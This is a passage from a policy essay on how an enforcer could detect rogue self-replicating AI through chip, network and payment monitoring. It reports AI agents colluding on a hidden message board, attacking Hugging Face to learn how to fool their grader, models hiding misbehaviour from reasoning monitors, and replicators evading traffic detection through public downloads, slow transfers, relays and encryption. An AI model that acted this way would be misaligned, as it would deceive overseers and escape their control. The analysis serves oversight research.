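Only the rule with four detectors meets the no-escape standard while keeping false alarms low, and it leaves little room for checking in stages. A replicator that the chip detector misses must set off two of the others to be caught, so the enforcer must run at least three detectors on all 10 million workloads. It can run the fourth only on workloads that set off exactly one alarm. The case for monitoring chips, networks and payments together rests largely on requiring both no escapes and few false alarms. An enforcer that could accept missing 2 per cent of replicators would need only two detectors, and could run one of them on just the workloads that the other had flagged.

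Axelsson cites proposals from 1988 to combine the two main detection methods of the time, one of which looks for known patterns of attack while the other looks for anything unusual. But real detectors seldom make independent mistakes. For example, a university group that has just rented a large number of chips to test AI agents might use far more computing power than it did last month, move large files of weights between machines, open thousands of connections, and pay from a new account because its grant has just arrived. Chip, network and payment detectors might all raise alarms for the same innocent reason. If 10 per cent of the chip detector's false alarms also set off the traffic detector, adding the traffic detector leaves 1,000 false alarms instead of the 10 that would remain if the errors were independent.

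Different detectors can also miss the same replicators. A replicator running on a reputable company's hijacked servers might look normal in both the company's chip records and its payment records, because the company was already using many chips and paying for them. If half of the replicators that one detector misses are invisible to every other detector, the enforcer will miss at least 1 in 200 replicators however many detectors it adds. The third and fourth data streams would then reduce privacy as much as before but improve safety much less than the table suggests.

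### Reading, profiling and acting on suspicion

An enforcer that still has too many false alarms could read the files, prompts and outputs on a machine to learn what it is doing, since chip records may show only that it is busy. AI companies already do some of this. OpenAI's technical documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of customers' agents and can stop a conversation. A flag means only that the agent's actions need review, and the company warns that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

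A workload's content would probably distinguish rogue workloads from innocent ones much better than chip records can, but it is also the most private material on a machine. An enforcer that read the content of every workload its chip detector flagged would read the files of about a thousand innocent people or companies for each replicator it found. An AI enforcer could read them quickly and might discard whatever it didn't need, but the owners would have to trust that it did.

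The enforcer could also profile the people behind the accounts. Suppose it selects 1 per cent of workloads based on who runs them, and these include 9 of the 10 rogue ones. If it watches only those 100,000 workloads with its original detector, it gets about 9 real alarms and 100 false ones. Profiling cuts false alarms a hundredfold without a better detector, but the enforcer misses one more replicator.

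Someone might fall in that 1 per cent because of a new account, an unusual country, or a history of reading about how to train models. Most people with any of these features would still be innocent, and they would now bear nearly all the false alarms. Profiling also works less well on rogue replicators than on human criminals. By definition, no person controls a rogue replicator, so the profile describes whoever owns the account or machine it has taken over. A replicator running on a hospital's hijacked servers would be judged by the hospital's good reputation.

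The remaining option is to act on suspicion and accept the harm to innocent people. Shutting down every flagged workload would stop 9.9 of the 10 replicators and interrupt about 10,000 innocent jobs. An enforcer that weighed only harms and benefits would do this if it judged one missed replicator worse than about a thousand wrongful shutdowns. Whether that judgment is defensible depends, as with the no-escape standard, on how much damage one copy could do.

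The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the enforcer does to the flagged workload. Pausing a student's experiment for half an hour does very little harm. Deleting it does more, and so does reporting the student to the police or cutting off a hospital's scheduling system. False alarms are therefore a reason to keep the enforcer's first response mild and reversible, whatever data it uses.

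### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and the incident offers evidence about how detection fails in practice. OpenAI's staff launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and more agents joined the attack as the staff launched further batches. Because staff launched the agents, this was not self-replication in the wild.

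*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an improvised message board. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had test problems that were impossible to solve as intended. The attackers targeted Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer would mark their answers.

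OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that responders traced to agents using an earlier message board and moving through the company's network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. An internal team had noticed similar activity a month earlier.

The breach ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its systems on 19 July but did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July. One of the main findings, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, is that OpenAI went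 a week without knowing this.

The alarm on 27 June was real, and more data would not necessarily have led the staff to a better decision. It is unclear whether earlier false alarms had made them less attentive, as Axelsson would have feared. The setting alone may explain their response, since people running a test of hacking ability expect to see activity that would be alarming elsewhere.

Chain-of-thought monitoring, which uses AI to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, might have prevented the breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already using it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations in which the attack began. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before the models breached Hugging Face.

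That estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it after the event, having used hindsight during the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. Its post also gives no false-alarm rate, so readers can't work out how many harmless experiments the monitor would have interrupted. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that our ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. The incident supports this only in part, because OpenAI had a useful detector but wasn't running it where it was needed.

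OpenAI responded by monitoring more. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, it also now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This follows the surveillance argument's pattern on a small scale, with a missed outbreak followed by wider monitoring and a readiness to act on suspicion. But OpenAI was expanding its monitoring of its own agents on its own machines. When it pauses a harmless experiment, most of the disruption falls on OpenAI itself, so it has a strong incentive to limit false alarms. An enforcer applying the same 30-minute rule to all the world's computers would disrupt other people's work instead.

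The investigation afterwards was limited instead by how much people could read. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long and many running to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). No team of people could have read them in that time. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

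That comes to about $300 per transcript. If each false alarm took as much analysis, one round of 10,000 would cost about $3 million, and daily rounds would cost over a billion dollars a year. A large government could afford this, and prices are falling, so cost alone is unlikely to stop an enforcer from investigating everyone it flags.

Reliability is a more serious problem. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent's account of a malicious act left out how deceptive the act was, and a second agent that reviewed the account suggested the account might have been too harsh. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues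 could not rule out that it had misled them.

Two AI reviewers built on the same model may share blind spots, so an enforcer cannot treat their findings as independent. People would also struggle to check the enforcer's conclusions, for the same reason they needed its help.

### When strong penalties favour faking

An enforcer's mistakes can also affect which kinds of AI system spread. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a world in which people evaluate AI systems and restrict the copying of those that seem to be serving only themselves. The penalty, π, is the fraction of its copies that such a system loses. Evaluators make the wrong judgment with probability ε. Four types of system compete, and m is the number of copies a system would make with no costs or penalties:

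- A self-directed system puts everything into replication and suffers the penalty unless the evaluators wrongly clear it. It makes m[1 − (1 − ε)π] copies.
- A compliant system spends a share c of its resources on helping people, and suffers the penalty only when the evaluators misjudge it. It makes m(1 − c)(1 − επ) copies.
- A display system pays a cost c_D to look compliant and always passes. It makes m(1 − c_D) copies.
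- An escape system pays a cost c_E to replicate through channels that people don't control. It makes m(1 − c_E) copies.

The type that makes the most copies takes over. In an example from Lo and Zhao, compliance reduces the number of copies a system makes by 10 per cent, display by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent, and evaluators are wrong 10 per cent of the time. The table shows how many copies each type makes, to the nearest whole number, for every 100 it would make without these reductions or any penalties.

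| Type of system | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 91 | 73 | 19 |
| Compliant | 89 | 87 | 82 |
| Display | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Escape | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Which type spreads | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

Real compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Below that range, a system does better by ignoring people and accepting the penalty. Above it, compliant systems lose so much from occasional wrongful penalties that the fakers, which are never caught, overtake them. This can happen without any system intending to deceive.

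Accuracy matters a great deal in this model. With the same costs, even the maximum penalty would favour real compliance if evaluators were wrong less than about 5.6 per cent of the time, but no penalty would if they were wrong 30 per cent of the time. An enforcer could see this as another reason to collect more data, but it could also raise the cost of faking, for instance with tests that are harder to pass by appearance alone. Raising that cost from 15 to 20 per cent removes the upper limit on the penalty without any improvement in accuracy. But if faking costs less than complying, no penalty favours compliance, however accurately evaluators judge everyone else.

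The costs in the example are illustrative. The model applies less well to replicators that are already loose, since they have escaped the penalties, than to the much larger number of AI systems that an enforcer would supervise in the hope of preventing an escape. Lo and Zhao cite some evidence for the effect among supervised systems. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, strong training pressure against misbehaviour visible in an AI model's reasoning led it to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents put much of their effort into understanding or fooling the system that graded them. An enforcer that punished every suspicious system severely might therefore see fewer alarms while the danger stayed the same.

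### Larger outbreaks are easier to notice

The example so far, with 10 rogue workloads in 10 million, is a hard case because rogue workloads are so rare. As rogue copies multiply, a smaller share of alarms are false. With 10,000 rogue copies among the 10 million workloads, the original detector would raise about 9,900 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about half of its alarms would be real even without a second source of data.

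An enforcer that can tolerate a small outbreak can also use a much less sensitive detector. Suppose the detector detects only 5 per cent of rogue copies but flags one innocent workload in 10 million. It will almost certainly miss the first copy. But if it detects each copy independently, its chance of detecting at least one of 60 copies is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. It would raise about one false alarm per round instead of 10,000.

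The drawback is the delay. Starting from one copy, a population that doubled every 54 minutes, the fastest pace in Palisade's experiment, would reach 60 copies in a little over five hours. One that doubled every three days would take about 18 days. The delay may be well worth accepting, unless a single copy could be catastrophic.

Groups also leave traces that a single copy would not. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents at OpenAI generated so much traffic that they crashed an internal service, and the company's monitoring raised an alarm. Hugging Face then discovered the break-in on its own systems and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) mention in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that by mid-September people had found further activity by OpenAI's agents, including messages on an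 old wiki and an attack on a software repository. Victims who notice an attack also help detect rogue systems, and they don't have to monitor anyone else to do it.

However, some of these traces came to light only weeks later, and noticing a trace does not necessarily stop the agents. After the crash, OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents set up a new message board. Victims do not always notice a problem either. For example, the owner of an infected TV box may see nothing worse than slow video.

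The calculation with 60 copies also has a weakness, because it assumes that each copy gives the enforcer an independent chance of detection. Copies of one model running the same software may all escape notice for the same reason. If they do, a detector that misses the first will miss the rest. But the copies cannot so easily avoid using more processors, electricity and bandwidth as their numbers grow. An enforcer that measures those totals might notice a large outbreak even if it cannot recognise a single copy.

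## How far monitoring of compute would have to reach

An enforcer has to know where processors are before it can tell how many an outbreak is using. Governments already collect some of this information. Several proposals would go much further, from keeping records of who buys advanced chips to controlling what people run on their own computers. These proposals are mostly meant to keep chips away from rival states or to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Few of the measures were designed for rogue replicators, and some that suit their original purpose would do little against a program running on other people's machines.

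### Chips and data centres

The least intrusive measure is a record of chip sales. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose treating advanced AI chips much as governments treat enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were in their recorded locations. When an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, officials would verify that it was out of use, so that nobody could secretly resell it.

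Chips could also report their location by exchanging signals with several landmarks and measuring the delays. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a landmark within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to check that it is in the right country. They also suggest making chips need regular cryptographic permission to keep working, so that a stolen chip would eventually stop.

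Hendrycks and colleagues believe firmware updates could add these features to existing chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis were less optimistic in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). They graded shipment tracking as technically ready in July 2025, but gave hardware-based location tracking their lowest grade, for measures without a working prototype. The two groups may disagree partly because they want the features for different purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and they don't expect perfect security. Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to dangerous AI development, and a halt would have to withstand governments that tried hard to cheat.

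Sales records could expose a smuggler or a company assembling a secret cluster, but they would not reveal a replicating AI that broke into a server in a known building, because the chip would still be at its recorded location. An enforcer could still use a complete register of chips to work out how large an outbreak in a given refuge could become.

A register of data centres goes further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Any linked set of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register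 at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find because of its size and power use, and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They chose a limit of 16 chips partly because lower limits looked increasingly infeasible, though they accept that it might have to drop to 8.

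The limit makes sense for training. The draft requires approval for any training run above 10^22 arithmetic operations and bans runs above 10^24. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the ban. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model, but training a banned one would be very slow.

An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could hold 16 copies of the smaller model in the Palisade experiment, which needed only one data-centre chip per copy. Registration alone would not protect larger sites either, since a copy could run inside a declared facility without the operator's knowledge.

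### Cloud customers and their work

Many organisations rent AI chips instead of buying them, and a register of owners doesn't cover the renters. US export controls had this gap until November 2026. Exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, but a Chinese company could use the same chips remotely in another country's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended the controls to this remote use in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November.

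Under the rule, exporters need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the data centre's customers have an ultimate parent company there. Data centres and exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), if a data centre starts serving such customers years after the original sale, whoever then holds the chips may need a licence, even if they had no part in that sale.

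A significant amount means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The draft treaty rates an H100 at 15,840 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Operators must add up the computing they supply across linked data centres, so that a customer can't avoid the rule by renting a little in each.

This rule would rarely catch a replicator. At one chip per copy, more than 700 copies could rent H100s without reaching the threshold. The rule also depends on where a customer is headquartered, and a replicator could pass that check with a stolen American identity. Barnett and colleagues list a more suitable measure for emergencies, in which cloud providers and other services that a rogue AI might use would strictly verify every customer's identity or require proof that the customer is human. That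 would make renting harder but would do little about hijacked servers, and it would affect everyone who rents even a single chip briefly.

Checking who the customers are can lead to checking what they do. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. To apply the exemption, somebody has to establish that the customer is running a recommender system and not training a language model.

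Inspectors can do some of this classification without reading anyone's files. With 2025 algorithms, chips training a model had to exchange data much faster than chips running a finished one, so network traffic helps distinguish the two. Scher and colleagues also propose measuring power use and heat, having operators declare what their chips are doing, and rerunning some declared jobs to see whether the results match. Alternatively, operators could connect chips with slow cables, which would let them run models but make large-scale training impractical.

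These measures could expose a secret training run, but a rogue copy is a finished model, and the draft treaty permits running finished models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI system than to verify that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. Rerunning jobs might still catch some rogue copies, because a copy that takes over a chip uses time that the operator has declared for other work. A copy that used only idle chips, or only a small share of each chip, would be harder to notice.

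The next layer is to inspect what a model is doing. For training runs between the two limits, the draft treaty requires developers to submit their code, give inspectors supervised access to all the training data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began.

Inspecting finished models as they run is more difficult. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies already check whether customers are trying to make biological weapons, but they are unsure how comprehensive these checks are. The checks cover requests that pass through a company's own systems, so they would miss a replicator that runs its own weights on a hijacked machine. To see what it was doing, the data centre's operator or the enforcer would need access to the machine's memory, including whatever else its owner kept there.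 Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could examine such material on site and report only a verdict.

### The falling threshold

All these limits depend on dangerous AI needing a certain amount of compute, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. If a capability takes C chips to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, after t years it will take C/g^t chips.

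Ho and colleagues put the rate at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Scher and colleagues use threefold, from an earlier study that Ho also led, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. The table shows how these rates would change the number of chips needed for a training job that needs 1,000 now, if the chips and the training time stayed the same.

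| Years from now | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 333 | 167 |
| 2 | 250 | 111 | 28 |
| 3 | 125 | 37 | 5 |
| 4 | 63 | 12 | Less than 1 |

The job would fit under the treaty's 16-chip limit in about two years and four months at the sixfold rate, nearly four years at the threefold rate, and about six years at the twofold rate. To keep detecting the same capability, a government would have to lower its limit every year, and it would soon reach the sizes at which Scher and colleagues expect the search to become difficult.

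Hardware also improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Together with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this would divide the cost of a given capability by 3.9 each year. Training that costs $10 million today would cost about $43,000 in four years, which a small business could afford.

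The four-year figure is uncertain, and estimates vary widely even within a single study. Ho and colleagues directly estimated how much models improved in a year with training compute held fixed, and got results from 0.1 to 1.6 units on their capability scale, with a median of about 0.4. Nobody has shown that the trend can continue until one chip does the work of a thousand, and some capabilities may need more compute than others however good the algorithms become.

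Progress could also be faster, or come in jumps. According to figures Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed about 7.2-fold on its own. That is nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. They worry more about such jumps than about a steady decline, which officials could plan for, because a jump might come with little warning. *Mechanisms to Verify* adds that much of the research behind this progress is ordinary engineering that AI systems may take over fairly early, which could speed it up.

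### From chips to researchers

If better algorithms keep making the limits useless, one response is to stop people from improving the algorithms, as the draft treaty does. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research on training a model across many scattered sites, and research on better AI chips and ways of manufacturing them. Parties to the treaty could not fund, publish or teach this research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

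Governments would then have to monitor people as well as machines. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on something close to them. They would also track these researchers' employment and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers. Monitoring only this group might be manageable, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, around a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and millions more have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The loss of privacy would depend heavily on which of these people officials chose to monitor.

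If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the limits on training, the cluster size that requires registration, and the boundaries of restricted research. The changes would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved them.

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research and say they want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible. They defend the restrictions partly because supervising some thousands of researchers could avoid the need to monitor billions of home computers once better algorithms make those dangerous. They doubt that anyone could do such monitoring and consider it morally undesirable to try.

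It is less clear whether the bargain would hold. Barnett and colleagues gave tracking key researchers their highest grade for technical readiness and monitoring chips through hardware features their lowest. The grades don't measure desirability, but a government in a hurry would probably start with measures it could already carry out, such as tracking researchers. That tracking would reveal less about AI research as AI systems did more of it. A small group with ordinary computers might also find a different approach to AI that needed few chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such efforts would be harder to detect than large ones.

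US chip rules have also moved towards checking who uses the chips, though less far. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how officials review some exports to China. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that applicants must describe how the recipient checks its customers' identities and list the intended remote users in China and certain other countries. By November, the Bureau was calling its new rule on remote use "a logical extension of existing controls".

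But controls have also shrunk. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, would have introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls on the weights of some AI models. It also warned cloud providers that helping certain foreign customers train such models could make them party to a violation. The Bureau never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, including the category it had created for model weights. Chip control may lead to wider monitoring, but in this case the United States withdrew the rule after industry and allied governments protested.

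### Training a model and running one

The falling threshold applies to training. Running a finished model takes far less compute, and for rogue replicators running is what counts.

The model that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's experiment had 27 billion weights. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text. If a model of that size learned from 10 trillion tokens, a plausible but assumed figure, training would take about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, more than the draft treaty allows. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, this would take 16 H100s more than three years, or a single H100 about 52 years.

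To run the model, a machine mainly needs enough memory. The model's 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Air and colleagues ran each copy on a single data-centre chip, an A100 or an H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory. At half a byte each, the weights would take up about 13.5 gigabytes and fit on some gaming graphics cards, though the model might lose some ability.

A ban on large training runs could therefore stop developers from training a model like this, but it could not recall one whose weights were already public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their limit by mid-2025. They accept that governments cannot stop people from using released models, and propose only to limit how much anyone can retrain them. They also warn that once running a model is enough to cause a catastrophe, governments will need more invasive measures to control how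 models are run as well as how they are trained.

While a dangerous capability still takes thousands of chips to train, officials need to inspect perhaps a few hundred large sites. If they wait until the weights are public, they may have to search every machine that can hold a copy. This difference is a good argument for monitoring early and narrowly. Barnett and colleagues likewise argue that targeted oversight now could reduce government intrusion later.

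Limits on future training are less reassuring about replicators that use existing models, because such limits will not change what those models can do. They could, however, stop the models available to replicators from getting much better, which might keep an outbreak at a level that ordinary computer security can handle.

### Controlling personal computers

An enforcer that still wanted to prevent every copy from running would also have to control people's own machines. Barnett and colleagues list this as a possible measure, in which governments would limit sales of personal computers and gaming chips and perhaps require monitoring on some of them. They give it their lowest readiness grade. They hope such machines could be exempt, unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous AI needs very little compute.

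In a 2011 talk about copyright, *The Coming War on General Computation*, the writer and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow explained why such control is so difficult. Film and music companies wanted computers that would run every program except those used to make illegal copies. Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build such a computer, because a general-purpose computer can carry out any instructions that fit in its memory, and forbidden programs consist of the same basic steps as permitted ones. The closest anyone can get is an ordinary computer with an extra program that watches what the owner runs, refuses some of it, and resists removal. He compared this program to spyware.

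The argument also applies well to AI models. Running one mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, which many games and scientific programs also do. A filter that looked for a particular weights file would fail if someone encrypted the file or altered a few of its numbers. To do better, the filter would have to examine each program as it ran and follow instructions from a remote authority that the owner could not overrule, which would in effect give that authority control of the machine.

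Physical limits can reduce the need for monitoring. A machine with 4 gigabytes of memory cannot hold a 54-gigabyte model, so nobody has to monitor it to check. The slow cables in the draft treaty also prevent a type of computation without anyone having to identify the programs involved. But such limits are crude, because they also hinder lawful users who need large memories or fast connections, and they protect less as models shrink.

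Phone makers already decide which apps many of their customers can install, and this imperfect filter keeps out a lot of malicious software. A filter that some owners evade may likewise be good enough if an enforcer only needs enough coverage to stop an outbreak from growing. The phone example is consistent with Doctorow's argument, since the maker controls the machine, but it also shows that many people will accept such control when they get something for it and can buy a different phone.

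The control system itself would also be worth attacking. If a billion computers had to obey instructions from one authority, a replicator that broke into that authority's systems could instruct all of them to install it, which would be faster than attacking one machine at a time.

### Whether small hidden systems matter

The main objection to extending monitoring this far is that the danger from a hidden system may depend on how strong it is compared with its opponents. An undetected replicator on 16 chips would face defenders with hundreds of thousands of chips. In contests between hackers and defenders, the stronger side usually has the advantage. If the danger does depend on relative strength, governments could tolerate small hidden systems and concentrate on large ones, which are also the ones they can find.

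The falling threshold looks less alarming from this point of view, because it describes the compute needed for a fixed capability, while the leading AI systems keep improving. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. If that continued for four years, the largest runs would use 625 times as much compute as today, and a hidden cluster of fixed size would fall behind by the same factor. Better algorithms would help both sides, so the hidden system would become more capable every year but still get weaker relative to its opponents.

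Defenders would also have each capability first. At the sixfold rate, training that takes 1,000 chips today would take only 16 a little over two years from now. Companies could use the capability in that time to find and repair the flaws a rogue AI might use it to exploit. How many they would repair is uncertain, given how slowly people fixed the flaw behind Code Red.

Scher and colleagues, by contrast, argue that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just from their share of the total, so governments should track down old chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them. They also expect some technologies to favour attackers, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Instructions for making a dangerous virus would still work even if defenders had better AI systems. Those defenders could develop vaccines faster or screen DNA orders, but they would have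 to succeed against every attack.

The objection also assumes that hidden systems are limited to models that hidden clusters could train. If a replicator were a stolen copy of a leading model, it would be as capable as the defenders' copies. The defenders would then have no two-year lead, though they would still have far more copies. How safe it is to ignore small clusters therefore depends a good deal on how well AI companies protect their model weights.

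Small systems can also add up. Ten thousand unregistered clusters of 16 chips would contain 160,000 chips, as many as a very large data centre. Training one model across all of them would be hard because the connections between them are slow, which is one reason the draft treaty restricts research on scattered training. Copies of a finished model can work separately, so slow connections would hinder them much less. A population of copies on that scale could be powerful even though each cluster was too small to find by its electricity use. To reach that size, however, it would have to take over thousands of machines, and each attempt would give defenders another chance to discover it, as the machines' owners might notice.

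For harms that depend on winning a contest, the objection is fairly strong and gives governments a good reason to monitor only large data centres and cloud providers. It is much weaker if a model that fits on a few chips could help kill millions of people. Governments can investigate which situation they face by testing small models that developers have already released, which doesn't require monitoring anyone's computer. The draft treaty similarly provides for evaluating new models trained between its two limits, so that officials can see what a given amount of compute now produces.

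## What monitoring of networks and payments adds

An enforcer that cannot see every chip could still look for signs of an AI copying itself to new ones. Each copy has to travel over a network, and if it runs on a rented machine, someone or something has to pay for it. Internet providers and banks already hold network and payment records for nearly everyone, so the enforcer could request existing data instead of installing meters on chips whose owners may refuse.

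### What traffic records show

Traffic records list which address connected to which, when, and how much data moved. Content is the data itself, such as the text of a message or the numbers in a weights file. An enforcer would probably start with traffic records, because they are much smaller than the content and the transfer of a weights file is large enough to stand out in them.

The 27-billion-weight model in Palisade's experiment takes up 54 gigabytes, or 432 gigabits. Sending it takes about 7 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, 72 minutes at 100 megabits a second, and 6 hours at 20 megabits a second, a common home upload speed. If an accountancy firm's servers normally send out two or three gigabytes a night, a 54-gigabyte transfer to an unfamiliar address would be obvious, and the firm's administrator might stop it before it finished.

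The same transfer would attract no attention at a university or a cloud company, where people download open models of this size every day. Air and colleagues list four signs defenders could look for: large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors, new programs for running models, and network scanning. But they point out that transferring large models and running them are routine wherever people work with AI.

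In a minority of successful runs, their agents also avoided sending the weights from one victim to the next. They worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face, though nobody had suggested this. Traffic records would then show a server downloading a popular model from its usual source, and the only trace of the break-in would be a small connection from another machine.

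A replicator could also send its weights slowly. Spread evenly over 30 days, 54 gigabytes comes to about 0.17 megabits a second, much less than a video call uses. But at that rate, each machine makes only one copy a month. On a quiet private network, a replicator of this size will therefore struggle to spread quickly without standing out. The constraint is weaker for smaller models. A model with two billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up one gigabyte, about as much as twenty minutes of high-definition video.

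Once the weights have arrived, a copy needs no further contact with the machine it came from, so the transfer that would reveal it may be over in minutes. This is again a reason to store everyone's traffic records in advance. Those records are sensitive even without content, because repeated connections to a cancer clinic, a trade union or a divorce lawyer reveal a good deal about the person making them.

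Traffic records may be most useful in their narrowest application, when the owners of private networks monitor their own traffic. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who thought Palisade's result might look "far less scary" in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring. An administrator knows what is normal on one network, but a national enforcer would have to learn this for millions. Most of the visibility the enforcer gained would be on the public internet, where large transfers are least informative.

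### What encryption hides

An internet provider usually couldn't tell an enforcer whether a suspicious transfer contained model weights, because the provider can't read encrypted traffic. Palisade's agents mostly copied their weights over SSH, an encrypted connection that system administrators use all the time, and downloads from ordinary websites are encrypted too.

Encryption leaves the addresses, timing and volume of network traffic visible. A replicator could hide the final address by sending its traffic through a relay, such as a virtual private network, so that the provider at one end sees only a connection to the relay. An enforcer with records from both ends could try to match the two connections by size and timing, but it would need the cooperation of every provider the replicator might use.

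To read the file itself, an enforcer must be able to decrypt everyone's connections or have access to a device at one end, where the data is readable. Keys that could decrypt everyone's connections would be extremely valuable to thieves, including a replicator. The alternative is to inspect files on the device, for example with an operating system program that examines large files before they are sent. Encryption therefore shifts the pressure for surveillance from a few hundred network companies to billions of personal machines, and toward the kind of resident monitoring program that Doctorow compared to spyware.

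Such a program would work reliably mainly on the machines of people whom no replicator had attacked, rather than on the machines an enforcer most needed to inspect. Palisade's agents took full control of each machine before they copied anything to it, and software with full control can usually switch off a monitoring program. Special hardware could make the program harder to disable, but most existing devices would need replacing.

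Device inspection also adds less than it seems to. A company that sees 54 gigabytes leaving its accounts server at night can pause the transfer without knowing what the file is. Reading the file matters more on networks where such transfers are common, but a replicator could disguise its weights there as easily as on a personal computer with a filter.

### How banks screen payments

Air and colleagues put the price of renting one suitable chip at one to two dollars an hour. Running a copy continuously would cost between $720 and $1,440 a month. A replicator that didn't steal its computing time would have to earn or steal that money and get a cloud company to accept it.

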